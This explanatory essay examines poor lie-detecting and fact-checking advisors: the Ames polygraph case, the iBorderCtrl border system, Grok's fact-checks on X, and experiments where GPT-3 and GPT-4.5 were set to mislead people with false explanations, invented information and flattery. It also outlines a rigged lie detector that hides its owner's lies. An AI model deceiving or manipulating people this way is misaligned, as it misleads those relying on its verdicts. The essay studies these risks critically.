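Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. According to the CIA Inspector General, he passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. By the second test, the agency knew that he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and a thorough background investigation had raised further questions about his spending, but nobody gave the examiners this information.

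On the first day of the 1991 test, the charts indicated deception when the examiner asked whether Ames was concealing contacts with foreigners. Four days later, Ames passed with a different examiner. Investigators then became less suspicious, partly because a report from Colombia also seemed to confirm that his wife's family was rich. They put the inquiry into his money on hold that autumn. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994.

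The Ames case shows how a wrong "pass" can do harm. The CIA already had good evidence against Ames and took it less seriously after the test, much as users of the poor advisor gave up correct answers. But a single case cannot show how often spies pass, and the polygraph was not the main reason Ames lasted so long. The Inspector General put most of the blame on inattentive managers and a lack of resources, and even listed the polygraph among the techniques that investigators had not fully used.

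### Lie detectors at borders

iBorderCtrl, a research project that the European Union funded with €4.5 million, tried to automate part of the border interview. Travellers would sit at home in front of a webcam and answer questions from an animated border guard, while software judged from their faces and behaviour whether they were telling the truth. The trial ended in 2019, according to The Star's *EU's lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021).

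The only available accuracy figure comes from an earlier system that iBorderCtrl's lie detector was modelled on. Best Practice AI, a website that collects examples of AI in use, reproduces a report that this system was about 76% accurate in a test on 30 people, half of whom lied on the researchers' instructions. If that means it judged 23 of the 30 people correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%.

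Even 76% accuracy would cause trouble at a border. If 100 of 10,000 travellers were lying and the system were equally accurate for lies and truths, it would catch 76 liars, miss 24 and flag 2,376 honest travellers as liars.

Nobody measured how the system performed in the trial. Patrick Breyer's page *iBorderCtrl* reports that the European Commission admitted, in reply to parliamentary questions, that the project had not evaluated how many people the software classed as possible liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often for some groups. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who sued for the project's documents, is a committed opponent of the technology, but the admission came from the Commission.

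The Commission defended the project by citing a technical review that had confirmed the "statistical significance" of the lie detector. This is a low standard, because a result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. A program that is right 52% of the time can meet the standard if researchers test it on enough people. According to Techdirt, the project conceded on its website only that the system could not be 100% accurate. Travellers could not tell from this whether it was right 95% of the time or 55%.

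#### Secrecy after the trial

Breyer's lawsuit led to the release of many heavily redacted documents. The EU courts let the authorities withhold those about the specific technology, including its reliability and the risk of false positives and false negatives, to protect the developers' commercial interests. *EU*, a report on the final 2023 ruling by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, explains that the court considered it enough for the public to learn the results of a research project. Those results could not include an error rate because nobody had measured one.

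The European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020) describes lie detection as one component of a completed research project, and the system does not seem to have entered routine use at any border. But according to Breyer, the EU funded a follow-up project, TRESSPASS, which tested ways to assess travellers' sincerity. Scientists at Manchester Metropolitan University, a member of the iBorderCtrl consortium, patented the lie detector and offered it for sale through the company Silent Talker.

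The consortium also hoped that its technology would serve other users and purposes, which could include hiring and insurance. A buyer would have little evidence of the lie detector's accuracy, since Breyer reports that the only scientific assessments came from the university that developed it. If an insurer installed it, the clerk using it would not know how accurate it was, like the game-show readers with an opaque advisor, but in this case the supplier might not know either.

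### Chatbots on social media

Far more people now ask chatbots whether something is true. On X, anyone can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, "is this true?" In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These chatbots check facts rather than detect lies, but a reader who believes one that wrongly calls a claim true is misled whether or not the claim was a lie.

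#### How often Grok is right

Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried outside X did better than the one that replied to users.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports the result of a later version of the study, which used 188 posts. Agreement was 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers, so by this measure Grok was about as close to a fact-checker as another fact-checker was. Because these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, they aren't comparable with the 54% that people average in lie detection. If professionals agree on only six posts in ten, nobody could agree with all of them much more often than that.

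Agreement rates also don't show whether Grok more often accepts false posts or rejects true ones, but Wack and Warren's own data give a rough idea. The data cover 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. The researchers had Perplexity check a sample of the verdicts, and it disagreed with about 16% of the "true" verdicts and 20% of the "false" ones. If Perplexity was right each time, about one in six "true" verdicts encouraged a reader to believe something false. Perplexity also makes mistakes, so the real share could be higher or lower.

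The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models had to choose among six grades, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They struggled, but did better when given evidence that the researchers had selected.

#### What readers get, and what they would get without it

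Grok usually answers within about a minute. In Wack and Warren's data, 30.4% of its answers named or linked to a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. Readers therefore could not easily check most of its verdicts.

The main alternative to Grok on X is Community Notes, in which users write corrections and rate one another's. Notes were visible on only 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok about, and they typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question. X also never displays notes that confirm a post is true. So most readers had no better check, and Grok would help them if it was more accurate than their own judgement.

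That could change if Grok draws people away from writing notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from the earlier trend. Renault and colleagues also saw a decline but did not establish that Grok caused it.

#### Effects on belief

Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to some of the 1,592 Americans in their study. The checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies, and the researchers call them generally informative. When people knew that a check came from Grok, their reactions depended on their political party, but this did not happen with Perplexity.

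This result is more encouraging than that of the earlier experiment, in which DeVerna and colleagues found no clear benefit from ChatGPT's replies. But advice can help on average and still do substantial harm when its verdicts are wrong, as in the experiments with GPT-5.1 described earlier. Nobody has measured this harm among people who use Grok on X. Wack and Warren could see what Grok answered, but not whether anyone believed it.

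### Advisors that are poor on purpose

So far, the poor advisors have failed unintentionally. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn of a malicious "lie detector" that would let lies pass while its users felt protected.

A careful fraudster would build a lie detector that works well but always calls its owner's lies true, because anyone who tested a program that was usually wrong would soon find out. Suppose the program is right about 90% of other statements. If ten of the clerk's 1,000 statements are the owner's lies, its accuracy drops only to 89.1%.

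The average judge would catch about five of those ten lies without the program. A judge who followed the program in half of their disagreements would catch two or three, and one who always followed it would catch none. Disclosing the program's 89.1% accuracy would make matters worse, because the figure is true and gives people good reason to follow the program. A tester would find the exception only by including the owner's own lies in the test.

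#### Explanations for false verdicts

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested an advisor that misled people half of the time. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each and could then change their rating. Some judged news headlines and others trivia. About half saw only a verdict, while the rest also read an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Participants learned only at the end that some verdicts were deliberately wrong.

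Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Explanations increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. One deceptive explanation supported a false headline about a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a nationwide bus tour and naming a city.

The paper's title is based on a different comparison, in which people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people's first ratings were mostly on the right side, so honest explanations often confirmed what they already thought and gave them little reason to change their ratings. The comparison between wrong verdicts with and without explanations is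 better evidence that the explanations themselves misled people.

The researchers had also picked the most suitable explanations, so unselected ones might have been less convincing. People were less easily persuaded to believe a false headline when the explanation would not have proved the verdict even if it were true. At least one trivia item seems to be mislabeled. The paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The headline results do not depend on this item.

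#### Chatbots that argue for the wrong answer

In a newer experiment, the AI could argue with the people it advised. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it to argue for a chosen answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to invent information. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

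In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student about a question the student felt unsure of. Students adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure, so the chatbot still had some influence even after four wrong answers in a row.

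Across the four experiments, students who got feedback on the right answers followed a reliable chatbot 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The chatbot's record had no significant effect in that case, so the results don't show that students preferred the unreliable one.

The AI was also more persuasive when it conversed with people than when it only stated its answer. Earlier evidence suggested that a chatbot people can question might do less harm than a fixed verdict, but the chatbot in that case was meant to help. A chatbot instructed to mislead can use the conversation to answer objections. In this experiment, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

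#### Has anyone done it?

Both studies are experiments. There seems to be no documented case of someone offering a real AI lie detector or fact-checker so that lies would go undetected.

The Ames affair includes a human counterpart, though. In 1988 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had one of its officers tell the CIA that careless work had exposed five of the agents Ames had betrayed. Some CIA officers doubted the story, but others found it plausible, and analysing it took up time over the next two years.

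A deliberately poor AI advisor would be hard to recognise even after people noticed its mistakes. Students whose chatbot had always been wrong rated accidental error and intentional deception as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). The secrecy around products such as iBorderCtrl would make recognising one even harder for outsiders.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

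The direction of the effect should carry over to real use better than its size. The loss of 4.6 percentage points with the opaque poor advisor depended on how accurate the users and the advisor were, and on how often the users followed its advice. At least one of these numbers is unknown for each of polygraph screening, border tests and Grok.

How often people follow advice could depend on the subject. Bhattacharya and colleagues chose an old game show because few people have strong feelings about who really climbed a mountain. Many posts on X are about politics, where people may accept only the verdicts that suit them. A poor advisor would then mislead mainly the people who wanted to believe the lie, and some of them would have believed it anyway.

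Higher stakes could make people rely on a machine's advice less or more. A border guard who fears letting a smuggler through may check more carefully than someone who stands to win three dollars, but may also follow the machine to avoid blame. Higher stakes also give liars more reason to prepare. The National Research Council warned that people can learn to control the bodily signs a polygraph records, and that spies have the strongest reasons to do so. Someone who plans to lie in writing could test the statement on a public chatbot and reword it until the chatbot labels it true. The contestants on *To Tell the Truth* could not rehearse against GPT-4, so the experiment may understate how many lies a real advisor would miss.

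Training offers less protection than one might hope. Ames passed the polygraph even though his examiners were professionals. In Danry and colleagues' study, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation. But the participants rated their own knowledge, and none of these experiments tested border guards or insurance investigators.

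Repeated use helps only people who find out when the advice was wrong. When the always-wrong chatbot in Jones and colleagues' first experiment disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Those students learned the right answer within minutes, whereas the CIA learned that the result of Ames's 1986 test was wrong only about eight years later.
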